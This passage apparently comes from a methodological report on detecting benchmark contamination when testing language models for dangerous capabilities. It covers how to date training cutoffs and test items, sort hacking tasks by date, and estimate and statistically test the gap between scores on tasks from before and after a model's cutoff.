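A few researchers train language models with a chosen cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of 12 models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion parameters and came close to ordinary models of roughly that size. These models are useful for financial forecasting, but they are far too weak to stand in for the models that developers test for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and Stadie also point out a problem that more computing power would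 not solve. A clean reference model needs a cutoff that predates every test question, so it has too little information about the recent world to stand in for the model under test.

Developers can at least run further training on their own models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They sorted public capture-the-flag challenges by difficulty. They trained on the high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, used Cybench (minus a few overlapping tasks) to decide when to stop, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

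That split, which was neither random nor by date, kept the professional challenges out of the fine-tuning data, but those challenges are public and may have been in the pretraining data. Splitting by competition date would not have ruled this out unless the test challenges were also newer than the pretraining data.

### Leaked items and leaked trends

Training a defect predictor on future data usually helps it a little with every change from the same period. When a language model's training data are contaminated, they often contain the test item itself or its answer, which may make one task trivial and leave the next unaffected.

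Schaeffer and colleagues found an extreme version of this. When they reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. The contaminated models had therefore memorised particular texts and learned no mathematics from them. But all the models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and without contamination they could solve almost none of the problems, so they had almost no mathematical ability that memorisation could have helped.

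The result in *CleanScore* was very different. Training on leaked items from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and by 51 points on rewritten versions. The exposed model correctly answered all 100 trained items and 98 of the 100 rewritten ones. The gain was still specific to the leaked items, but it did not depend on their wording. An evaluator who reworded an old test and saw no drop in the score therefore could not conclude that the test was clean.

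The contrast with defect prediction is a matter of degree. Ding and colleagues found that in one widely used dataset 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were exact copies of training examples. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* describes a leak that did not involve copies. Its model used only what was known when each line was written, yet it predicted which lines would be gone within ninety days with an AUC of 0.92, a score its developers did not believe. They had split the lines by file, but lines in different files often share an event, such as a commit that deletes a whole feature, so what happened to the training lines revealed what happened to the test lines.

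When some benchmark tasks have leaked into a language model's training data, its average score is a poor measure of its capability. A model that solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks may have worked out all 20, or remembered 15 and worked out 5. Splitting the tasks by date at least lets evaluators separate those the model could have seen from those it could not.

### What the test is a test of

A defect predictor forecasts, so it must not use information from after the date of its forecast. Forecasting tests are the closest match to this among tests of language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers ask a model about past events as if from an earlier date, to avoid waiting months for the answers. If the model was trained after the events, its training data may include the outcomes, which is time-travel leakage in the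 original sense.

Even the choice of questions can give away answers in a forecasting test. Suppose a researcher in 2025 picks a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", because it now has an answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model can therefore answer correctly if it has the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers this way.

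A capability test measures what a finished model can do now, so the model may use most knowledge that appeared after the test task was written. Suppose a model learned a new hacking technique from an article published in 2026 and uses it to solve a task from a 2022 competition. A forecaster in 2022 could not have used that technique, but the solution is fair in a capability test because an attacker who uses the model today gets the technique too. The only requirement is that the model has not seen the solution to that particular task.

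So a lower score on newer items means different things in the two fields. Defect prediction researchers want the test to include changes in a project, because the tool's users will face them. If bugs become harder to predict, the lower score accurately reflects how well the tool will work. In a capability test, newer items may be harder simply because competition organisers made them harder, and then the drop doesn't show whether the old score was inflated. Hacking is a partial exception, since people who worry about attacks on next year's software do want something like a forecast.

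### Questions with no place in time

Every code change has a date, and its label becomes known at some later date. Many biology questions have only the date they were written. A question about how a common laboratory method works may have been written in 2026, but its answer has been in textbooks for decades.

Splitting by date matters less when the data have no temporal order. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compares random and time-ordered tests on many datasets and concludes that random cross-validation is adequate for typical datasets without temporal structure. For a biology benchmark, a split by writing date could still show whether a model had memorised the benchmark's own questions. It can't separate models by their knowledge of the underlying biology, because every recent model was trained on the textbooks. That training doesn't make a test of knowledge defective, since memorised knowledge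 can be dangerous too.

### The mistake that corresponds to random cross-validation

In dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent mistake to random cross-validation is running an old public test on a new model without comparing the test's publication date with the model's training cutoff. A warning against random cross-validation itself would not change what evaluators do, since they rarely train anything and so seldom use it.

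This mistake is easier to miss because it gets worse while the test stays the same. Cybench's tasks were recent when the benchmark came out, but they are all old for a model with training data up to 2026. If each new model scores higher than the last, part of the rise comes from better hacking and part from greater exposure to the tasks, and the scores alone do not show how much comes from each.

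Developers may also train on public tests deliberately, and for good reasons. When Wallace and colleagues made gpt-oss as capable as they could at biology, they included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP in the training data and then measured its ability with other tests. Testing that model on the WMDP questions afterwards would have provided very little evidence of its ability.

### Which routes a temporal split closes

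The fourth step of the argument is that a split by date removes the extra information. Whether it does depends on how the information gets in. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each. They point out that keeping a test private, probably the most common precaution, prevents only one of the five.

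The table applies their types to a temporal split, in which each test item first became public after the model's cutoff. The verdicts in the last column are inferred from their definitions, assuming the publication and cutoff dates are right.

| Type | What gives the answer away | Does a temporal split close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in the training data in any form | Yes |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | Only if that material is also newer than the cutoff |
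| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Yes, if the event is newer than the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many similar items with the same pattern | No |
| Acquired | Something the model finds during the test | No |

Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase or translation of an item counts as direct because it could not exist without the item. By this rule, a competitor's write-up of a hacking challenge is also direct contamination, while a public security advisory that the challenge's creator used as a source is derivative.

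A recent date is most likely to mislead an evaluator in cases of derivative contamination. A test built this month from weaknesses that were public in 2023 looks new, but its answers have been available since then. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where this is endemic, because experts there usually publish the facts of a case before anyone builds a test from it.

Older sources, however, help models on only some kinds of questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds, both based on dated mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, all six models did worse on papers from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points when another model marked the answers. On multi-step questions that a language model composed from the papers' theorems, eight models did about 2 points better on the later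 papers. Having read a paper seems to help most with questions that stay close to its wording, so a benchmark that only asks for facts from its sources is at greater risk from contamination than one that requires the model to work out the answer.

Temporal contamination depends on when the event happened, so the date of the question can mislead. Someone can write a new question today about which gene was linked to a disease in 2024, but a model trained in 2025 can recall the discovery.

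Distributional contamination survives a temporal split because a new item can follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues suggest changing names and numbers, or adding irrelevant clauses, and reporting scores on both the original and altered items. But this type probably should not always count as contamination in a test for danger. If a model solves a new hacking challenge because it has seen many like it, it will probably also succeed against real systems with the same weakness. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar weaknesses.

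Acquired contamination occurs during the test, not during training. A model that can search the web may find a solution published that morning, however recent the task is.

### How often evaluators report such controls

Angulo and colleagues also checked what evaluators disclose. Two people outside their team used a fixed manual to code 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third parties. Three documents dropped out, leaving 38. For each document, the coders looked only at the first capability score in the text and recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each kind of control.

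Only 8% of the documents fully reported a date-based control, such as comparing the model's cutoff with the dates of the test items. These were all benchmark papers, and none of the 12 system cards fully reported one. Another 8% of the documents mentioned dates without the necessary detail. No document dealt with all five types of contamination.

The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Over the 29 documents in the main round, kappa for the eight things they coded ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one of the coders later recoded some documents, agreement with that coder's earlier answers was 0.84.

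Kappa can be low even when coders agree often, if almost every answer is the same. Suppose two coders each find a date control in one document out of 29, but not in the same one. They agree on 27 documents, or 93%, yet kappa is about zero because two people who nearly always answer "absent" would agree that often by chance. The actual coders agreed on date controls 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. This is enough to trust the finding that date controls are rare, but too few documents described one to show whether two readers would agree about such a document.

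The low agreement is a more serious problem for acquired contamination. The coders gave the same answer in only 55% of cases, and more than half of their remaining disagreements were about whether a model could access anything outside itself during the test.

The audit also covered only part of each document. If a system card opened with a mathematics score and discussed the dates of its hacking tasks fifty pages later, the coders would not have recorded that discussion. The 8% describes how evaluators report a typical score, and the figure for dangerous-capability tests could be higher or lower.

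### The claims that transfer

An evaluator can't use Tan and colleagues' average drop of 18.4 points to estimate how inflated a language model's score is, because both the leak and the test are of a different kind for language models. The claims that carry over are about what an evaluator may conclude.

- A score on an old public test is weak evidence of how a model would do on a task with no published solution. Like a cross-validated score, it comes from a test in which the model may have had information that it would lack in use.
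- If an item and the material behind it are both newer than everything the model trained on, the model can't have memorised the answer in training. This holds for a model of any size, and the evaluator does not need to see the training data, only to know when they end.
- The question and the answer need separate dates, just as a code change and its label do. If a competition uses a challenge in March and the first solution appears in May, a model with an April cutoff may have seen the challenge but not the published solution.
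- One division of the items is thin evidence. An evaluator who can test several models with different cutoffs should do so and report how much the results vary, as defect prediction researchers do with repeated splits.

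## Dating the training data and the test items

A temporal split needs a date for each test item and a date for the model. An item's first-public date is the date the public could first read the item, its answer or material that reveals the answer. The model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it shows knowledge of a given kind of source, such as news reports or write-ups of hacking contests. An item belongs in the clean group if its first-public date is later than the effective cutoff plus a safety margin.

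Dating the training data and the test items takes some work, because developers usually announce a single cutoff for the whole model and many benchmarks give only their own release date.

### One stated cutoff for several stages of training

The stated cutoff usually describes pretraining, but post-training comes later and can use newer data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports a perfect score by an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released on 19 February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad took place on 21 July 2025, almost six months after the cutoff but almost seven months before the release. The paper acknowledges that contamination is still possible, because Google could have included newer material in post-training.

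Developers also use the word "cutoff" for different things. Anthropic's developer documentation gives two dates per model, a training cutoff and an earlier "reliable" cutoff. These are July 2025 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and January 2026 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the training cutoff for Haiku 4.5 but the reliable cutoff for Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator who relied on the help page would overlook five months of Sonnet 4.6's training data.

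The two dates differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. When a developer collects the data, little text has yet been written about the last few months, so the model's recall of them is patchy. The later date matters for contamination, since a single early write-up can reveal the solution to a task. A few early copies may still have little effect on the score, as with Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, but fewer copies may be enough to affect the scores of much larger models.

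### Estimating the effective cutoff from Wikipedia

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to estimate it without seeing the training data. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

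where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Text that a model trained on tends to have low perplexity.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and collect a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
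2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. The estimate for RedPajamas was much less accurate, since its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019 but its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

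Cheng and colleagues could find out why, because these models' training data are public. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajamas' data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected repeatedly over time. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia articles that were made years earlier and never updated.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss many. In one dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. In RedPajamas' data, one version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten times. Another model, FalconRW, still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, because other sites had copies.

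It would be a mistake to use such an early estimate as the boundary for a contamination test. The method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model knows best, which can be much older than the latest document it trained on. By the Wikipedia estimate, a test item from 2021 would look clean for RedPajamas, even though the training data ran into 2023. When the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the evaluator should keep the stated one. As a formula, an item is clean if

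*F* > max(*S*, *E*) + *m*,

where *F* is its first-public date, *S* the stated cutoff, *E* the effective cutoff and *m* the margin.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to what a benchmark evaluator needs, using 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. These are new texts rather than revisions of old ones, so a model's perplexity should rise on articles published after its training data end. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web crawls in the Pile end. However, the pandemic also changed what newspapers wrote about at that time, which could have made the articles harder to predict for any model without later data. Every model in the experiment had crawl data that ended by 2020, so there was no model with later data for comparison.

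The method also needs the model's probability for every token in a text the evaluator chooses, which the companies behind the strongest models do not usually provide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurements on five more models, but evaluators of closed models generally have to ask the models questions instead.

### Asking the model about dated events

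An evaluator can ask a model about events with known dates and see when the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this with 1,713 questions about the news and looks for dates when accuracy changes abruptly. A model may have more than one such date if its training stages ended at different times.

When a model cannot search the web, a correct answer about an unpredictable event is good evidence that its training data includes material from after the event. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the data ends before it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested small models on 18 facts that change over the years, phrasing each question three ways. The models' training data ran to about 2023, but the recency of their answers did not clearly indicate that year.

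Models may also know about a change and still give the old answer by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer for merged units in 89% to 100% of cases. A plain question would therefore make most models that knew of the reform look outdated, while a question that named the reform would bring out their newer knowledge. To find contamination, an evaluator should try several phrasings and use the result from the one that draws out the most knowledge.

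Language models can acquire knowledge of hacking contests long after the contests take place. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked 12 models from 2022 to 2026 to name challenges from USTC Hackergame, a capture-the-flag contest that a Chinese university's Linux group has run every year since 2014, and checked the answers against the official write-ups. Specific knowledge of the challenges appeared within a window of about nine months, although many of the challenges were already years old. An evaluator who used knowledge of Hackergame to date the earlier models would have placed their training cutoffs years too early.

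An evaluator can use questions about recent events to show that a model's training data run later than its developer stated, but not that they end earlier. For a hacking benchmark, the questions should cover other hacking contests as well as the news, because material about each may enter the training data at different times.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *IdeaScientist* that shows how little a failed recall test can prove. They tested whether AI systems could propose research directions that people later published. Their targets were papers from 1 January 2026 onwards, and they blocked the systems from searching for papers that new. This date limited only the search and was not any model's training cutoff.

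Liu and colleagues tested whether the models already knew the targets by picking ten of the papers at random, giving five models the title of each, and asking what the paper was about. None of the 50 answers showed any knowledge of the paper. But one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, before any of the papers, so its ten answers could not have shown such knowledge.

The other four models came out between March and May 2026 and could have been trained on some of the papers. Ten papers are too few to settle whether they were. A model that could recognise one target paper in ten would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of recognising none in a random sample of ten. Even for a model that could recognise a quarter of them, the chance would be about 6% (0.75¹⁰).

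Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not rule out contamination and can't detect memory of a paper's method or of a paraphrase. They used only titles because an abstract would have given away the content. Asking the same questions about equally obscure papers from well before the cutoff would help to interpret the result. If the models can't describe those papers either, the questions are too hard to detect contamination.

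### What developers must disclose about dates

The EU's AI Act now requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content that includes more than a single cutoff date. The template for this summary, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), asks for the month and year in which the developer last collected or obtained training data, and whether training continues on newer data. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers who crawl the web themselves must also give the first and last month of the crawl.

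The date of the last collection is more useful to an evaluator than an ordinary knowledge cutoff, because data collected by that date can't include a page that appeared later. But the template has only one date for the whole model, rather than separate dates for pretraining and post-training. A developer who trains a released model further may have up to six months to update the summary, so the published date can be too early. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

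Compliance is patchy. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which tracks the summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*, has found 80. It could find none for 46 models that seem to need one, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab gave a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary that it has graded. A poor grade doesn't mean that the date is missing, because the grades cover much more than dates and the lab is largely concerned with copyright holders.

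A precise date can still leave out some of a model's training data. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) gives the date 28 April 2026 in its summary for Apertus 1.5, but only for the pretraining data. Later training stages add more text. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the training text in its summary for Claude Opus 5.

If the training cutoff is uncertain, the evaluator can use the model's release date instead. *LLMLagBench* treats the release date as a hard upper bound on the cutoff for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. The date is less reliable for models available only through a company's servers, because the company could change them later. For these models, the evaluator should record the exact version and the test date.

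The release date is the safest boundary, but it can exclude many items. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it would exclude everything from the almost 13 months between the stated cutoff and the release. A margin of, say, three months after the cutoff keeps more items. It is long enough to absorb a cutoff rounded to the nearest month and small errors in the items' dates, but it protects against newer post-training data only if those data end within the three months. There seems to be no agreed length for the margin. It is better to choose one before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick the margin that gives the result the evaluator wants. If enough items remain, the evaluator can also report the result with the release date as the boundary.

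### Which date counts for a software vulnerability

Suppose a task asks a model to exploit a real security vulnerability in an open-source program. At least five events could be used to date the task.

| Event | What the public can read from then on | Does it reveal the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer introduces the fault | The faulty code, with nothing to mark it as faulty | No |
| The project publishes a patch | The faulty lines and their replacement | Usually a large part of it |
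| Someone publishes a security advisory | The affected versions and the type of weakness, sometimes the cause | Sometimes |
| A researcher publishes a write-up or working exploit | How to attack the program | Yes |
| The benchmark comes out | The task, often with its solution | Yes, if the solution is included |

A test item's date is the date of the earliest event that reveals a substantial part of the answer. For open-source software, this is usually the publication of the patch. Anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to see what was wrong, and a project may publish it well before the advisory, without mentioning security.

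This rule excludes tasks that a model would still have to solve, since a patch doesn't contain a working exploit. But a patch can reveal the fault, and finding the fault is often a large part of the work. Wrongly excluding a clean task only makes the sample smaller, which is less harmful than making the clean score unreliable by including a contaminated one.

The public usually can't read the patched source code of closed-source software, so an advisory or write-up may be the first text to reveal a vulnerability. A vulnerability's catalogue number is a poor substitute for a disclosure date. The year in a CVE number, the most common kind, may be the year someone reserved the number, not the year the details became public.

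The date the fault entered the code doesn't matter for dating a test item. The model may have trained on the faulty program, but nothing in the code marks the fault, and any model an attacker would use may have trained on the same program.

A task should be dated by its benchmark's release only if the benchmark's creators wrote it from scratch and kept it private until then. Cybench's tasks come from earlier contests, so each should be dated no later than its own contest. Recorded talks also count as publications, since training data can include audio and video. OpenAI lists more than a million hours of each in the training data of GPT-6 Astra, some of it as transcripts.

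### Errors in the dates of code changes

Evaluators will usually take the date of a patch from Git, the most common version control system. Git normally gets this date from the developer's own computer without checking it against an independent clock, and people or programs can set it to anything. For example, the Git history of the Go programming language shows work beginning in 1972. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) explains this as a deliberate tribute to Brian Kernighan's "hello world" program.

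The dates on commits (recorded changes) can be wrong. Among 23 million commits in 282,781 GitHub repositories, 4,735 had dates before November 1990, nearly all of them 1 January 1970, the date computers display for a timestamp of zero. Eleven had dates in 2025, 2027 or 2037, although the dataset came out in 2019. More often, a commit was dated earlier than the one it built on, with 18,762 confirmed cases, less than 0.1% of all commits. In a sample of 20, 17 were out of order by less than a day and one by almost 19 days.

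Errors of this size hardly matter when the margin is several months. The true error rate is probably higher, though, because a search like this finds only impossible dates, not wrong dates that look plausible. Defect prediction depends on the same timestamps, but of 239 papers on software repositories that used dated data, 149 did not describe any filtering or cleaning.

Confusing Git's two dates can cause a much larger error. The author date is when someone first made the change. The committer date is when someone last modified the commit, and it moves forward if a developer reapplies the change elsewhere in the project's history. Suppose a project published a patch in November 2025 and reapplied it to a newer branch in March 2026. The committer date would be March, and a task based on the patch would wrongly appear to postdate a January 2026 cutoff.

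The author date is the safer choice. It may be too early, because developers sometimes write a patch in private and publish it weeks later, but then the evaluator at worst discards a clean task. If a task depends on the exact date, the evaluator should look for independent evidence, such as a dated software release that contains the patch.

*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) points out that forks, which are independent copies of a project, typically take over patches by rebasing. This Git operation rewrites part of the history, so the history doesn't reliably show when a patch reached the fork. For a vulnerability in a fork, the evaluator should also look up the patch in the original project and use the earlier of the two dates.

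### Items without a date

Web archives can show that a test item was public before the cutoff, but they can rarely show that it first appeared afterward. If the Internet Archive has a copy of a task from December 2025, the task was public by then. A task with no archived copy may still have been public, because the archive doesn't save every page.

An evaluator needs evidence that nobody could have published an undated item earlier before placing it in the clean group. For instance, the task might depend on a fault that first appeared in a program version from June 2026, or contest organisers might confirm that they wrote it for a June contest and kept it secret until then.

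These rules follow for each undated item:

1. Search web archives, code repositories and contest sites for the earliest copy of the task, its solution and the material behind it. If any revealing copy predates the cutoff, put the item in the "before" group.
2. Otherwise, look for evidence that rules out publication before the end of the margin. If there is some, put the item in the clean group.
3. If neither search settles the matter, leave the item out of both groups and report how many such items there are.

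A file's upload date is not enough for the second rule, because a repository created in 2026 can contain a task from 2019. The third rule can work when a minority of the items lack dates, but a benchmark with almost no dated items needs a different approach.

A private test item has no publication date, but a developer can still receive it when an evaluator runs the test on the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, or data that users have explicitly allowed the company to train on. Evaluators with private items should therefore check each company's terms on data use and record when they first sent it each item.

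### Sorting 54 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has a hacking benchmark of 54 tasks drawn from past contests and real vulnerabilities. The model's stated cutoff is the end of January 2026. The evaluator asks the model about the news and other hacking contests, finds no later knowledge, and keeps that date. Before running the test, the evaluator chooses a margin of three months, so a task counts as clean only if it became public after 30 April 2026.

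Of the benchmark's 54 tasks, 22 are dated before the stated cutoff, 20 are dated after it, and 12 have no date. The evaluator then checks each task's history.

- Three of the 20 later tasks come from vulnerabilities with advisories from the summer of 2026, but the projects had published the patches before the end of January. These tasks move to the "before" group.
- Two more became public in March 2026, which is inside the margin. The evaluator sets them aside.
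- The archives do not settle the date of any of the 12 undated tasks, so these also stay out of both groups.

| Group | By the benchmark's dates | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 22 | 25 |
| Inside the margin | not separated | 2 |
| After the cutoff and margin | 20 | 15 |
| Undated | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 54 | 54 |

The checks remove a quarter of the tasks that had looked clean, leaving only 15 of the 54 as the clean group for comparing scores. The evaluator should publish each task's date and the evidence for that date. If a successor model has training data up to the autumn of 2026, most of those 15 may become "before" tasks, and whoever tests it will have to sort the list again.

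## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

With the tasks sorted by date, an evaluator can compare the model's success rates on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. A model that does much better on the older tasks may have learned some of their solutions in training, or the older tasks may be easier. The evaluator can't distinguish these explanations from the two success rates alone.

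### The procedure and the gap formula

1. Fix the two groups before running the model.
2. Run the model on both groups under the same conditions, with the same tools, step limit and number of attempts, and without web access.
3. Subtract the success rate on the new tasks from the success rate on the old ones. The result is the post-cutoff gap.
4. Compute a confidence interval for the gap.
5. Check other explanations, for example by comparing only tasks of similar difficulty, or by running a second model with a different cutoff on the same tasks.

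Suppose the model learned the solutions to a share *c* of the old tasks and solves those tasks at rate *m*. It solves the other old tasks at rate *a* and the new tasks at rate *b*. Its success rate on all the old tasks is *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*, so

gap = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a* − *b* = *c*(*m* − *a*) + (*a* − *b*).

The term *c*(*m* − *a*) is the effect of contamination. The term *a* − *b* combines difficulty drift with anything else that makes the new tasks harder for this model. For instance, a new hacking task might involve software released after the cutoff, which the model's training data covers less well.

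Either term can produce the whole gap.

| | *c* | *m* | *a* | *b* | Old tasks solved | New tasks solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Drift alone | 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

With contamination alone, the score on the old tasks is 15 points too high. With drift alone, that score is correct, and the model does worse on the new tasks only because they are harder. The percentages don't help tell the cases apart, because a clean model with *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.40 would also score 55% and 40%.

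Zhang and Stadie proved that scores from before and after the cutoff, however many there are, cannot determine how much leakage inflated the result unless the evaluator adds information from outside the test. A model that solves 60% of the old tasks may have worked out every task it solved (*c* = 0, *a* = 0.6) or recalled every one (*c* = 0.6, *m* = 1, *a* = 0). Without an assumption about drift, its score on the new tasks cannot rule out either explanation.

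Zhang and Stadie also found large gaps where contamination was impossible, so a gap alone is not evidence of contamination. They gave each of five leading models forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, and split each model's questions at the median date. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, probably because a model's training data is more relevant to events just after its cutoff than to events a year later. When the researchers limited all five models to questions from the same few months, the gaps almost disappeared.

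The formula also shows that contamination adds less to a strong model's score. With *c* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, it adds 15 points if the model would otherwise solve 40% of the tasks, but only 3 points if it would otherwise solve 80%. A model that can already solve nearly every task may show almost no gap even if every write-up was in its training data.

The formula *c*(*m* − *a*) measures the effect of contamination only if, without the leak, the model would have solved the learned tasks at the same rate as the other old ones. If easy tasks attract the most write-ups, the model would have done better on the learned tasks anyway, and the formula overstates the effect.

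The rate *m* depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated models lost more of their advantage when the solutions were long or the temperature was high (a higher temperature makes a model's word choice more random). If the same holds for much larger models, a long hacking task could show a smaller gap than a short quiz question even when the same share of solutions had leaked.

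### How many tasks the comparison needs

In the 54-task benchmark sorted earlier, 25 tasks were from before the cutoff and 15 were clean. Suppose the model solves 15 of the 25 old tasks (60%) and 6 of the 15 new ones (40%). The gap is 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/25 + 0.4 × 0.6/15) = 0.16, or 16 points.

A 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about −11 to +51 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large gap, no gap, or a model that does somewhat better on new tasks.

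To plan a better test, the evaluator can ask how many tasks would reliably reveal a true gap of 20 points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. This requires the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. With *n* tasks in each group and true rates of 60% and 40%,

*n* = 2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.2² ≈ 94.

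The evaluator needs about 94 tasks per group, or 188 in total, to detect a 20-point gap, but Cybench has only 40. Detecting a 10-point gap would roughly quadruple the number of tasks needed, because that number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

With only 25 old tasks and 15 new ones, the test has about a one in four chance of detecting a true 20-point gap. It would reliably detect only gaps of about 45 points (2.8 × 16) or more. Old tasks are easy to find, but even an unlimited number of them would lower that threshold only to 35 points if there were still just 15 new tasks.

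Running each task many times makes the score on those tasks more precise, but it doesn't make 15 tasks more representative of new tasks. Tasks from one contest also tend to resemble each other, so 15 tasks from two contests give less information than 15 tasks from 15 contests. Zhang and Stadie accounted for this similarity in their intervals by resampling whole clusters of questions from the same source and month. For every result that was not significant, they also reported the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, calculated as 2.8 standard errors. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should do the same, since "no significant gap" means very little when the test could reliably detect only gaps of 45 points or more.

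### Where the method came from

A few tasks are enough to detect a very large gap between scores before and after the cutoff. In March 2023, Horace He tweeted that on Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) built on such informal reports in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, which they call the first rigorous, large-scale study of this kind.

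The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, on problems from Codeforces and Project Euler. Codeforces provided 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, provided 765 from before and 72 from after. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the models could have seen it in training.

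If the models learned solutions from the web, they should do better on old problems with many copies than on equally difficult ones with few. For new problems, the number of copies should make no difference, because those copies appeared after the training data ended. Roberts and colleagues tested this with a regression that controlled for each problem's difficulty rating. The table shows odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio of 1.045 means that the odds rise by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of copies.

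| Model and site | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (not significant) | No problems solved |

This is better evidence than a gap alone. Difficulty drift can make all the new problems harder, but it doesn't explain why widely copied old problems are easier than rarely copied ones with the same rating. If popular problems were easier in some way the ratings don't capture, the link should also appear after the cutoff. It did not for GPT-4 on Codeforces, where the 95% interval for new problems, 0.986 to 1.014, excludes the value for old ones.

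The effect on Codeforces was small, though. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of passing a test, one more unit on the scale would raise that chance to about 51% on Codeforces and about 60% on Project Euler. Neither model solved any of the new Project Euler problems, so those problems can't show whether the number of copies mattered.

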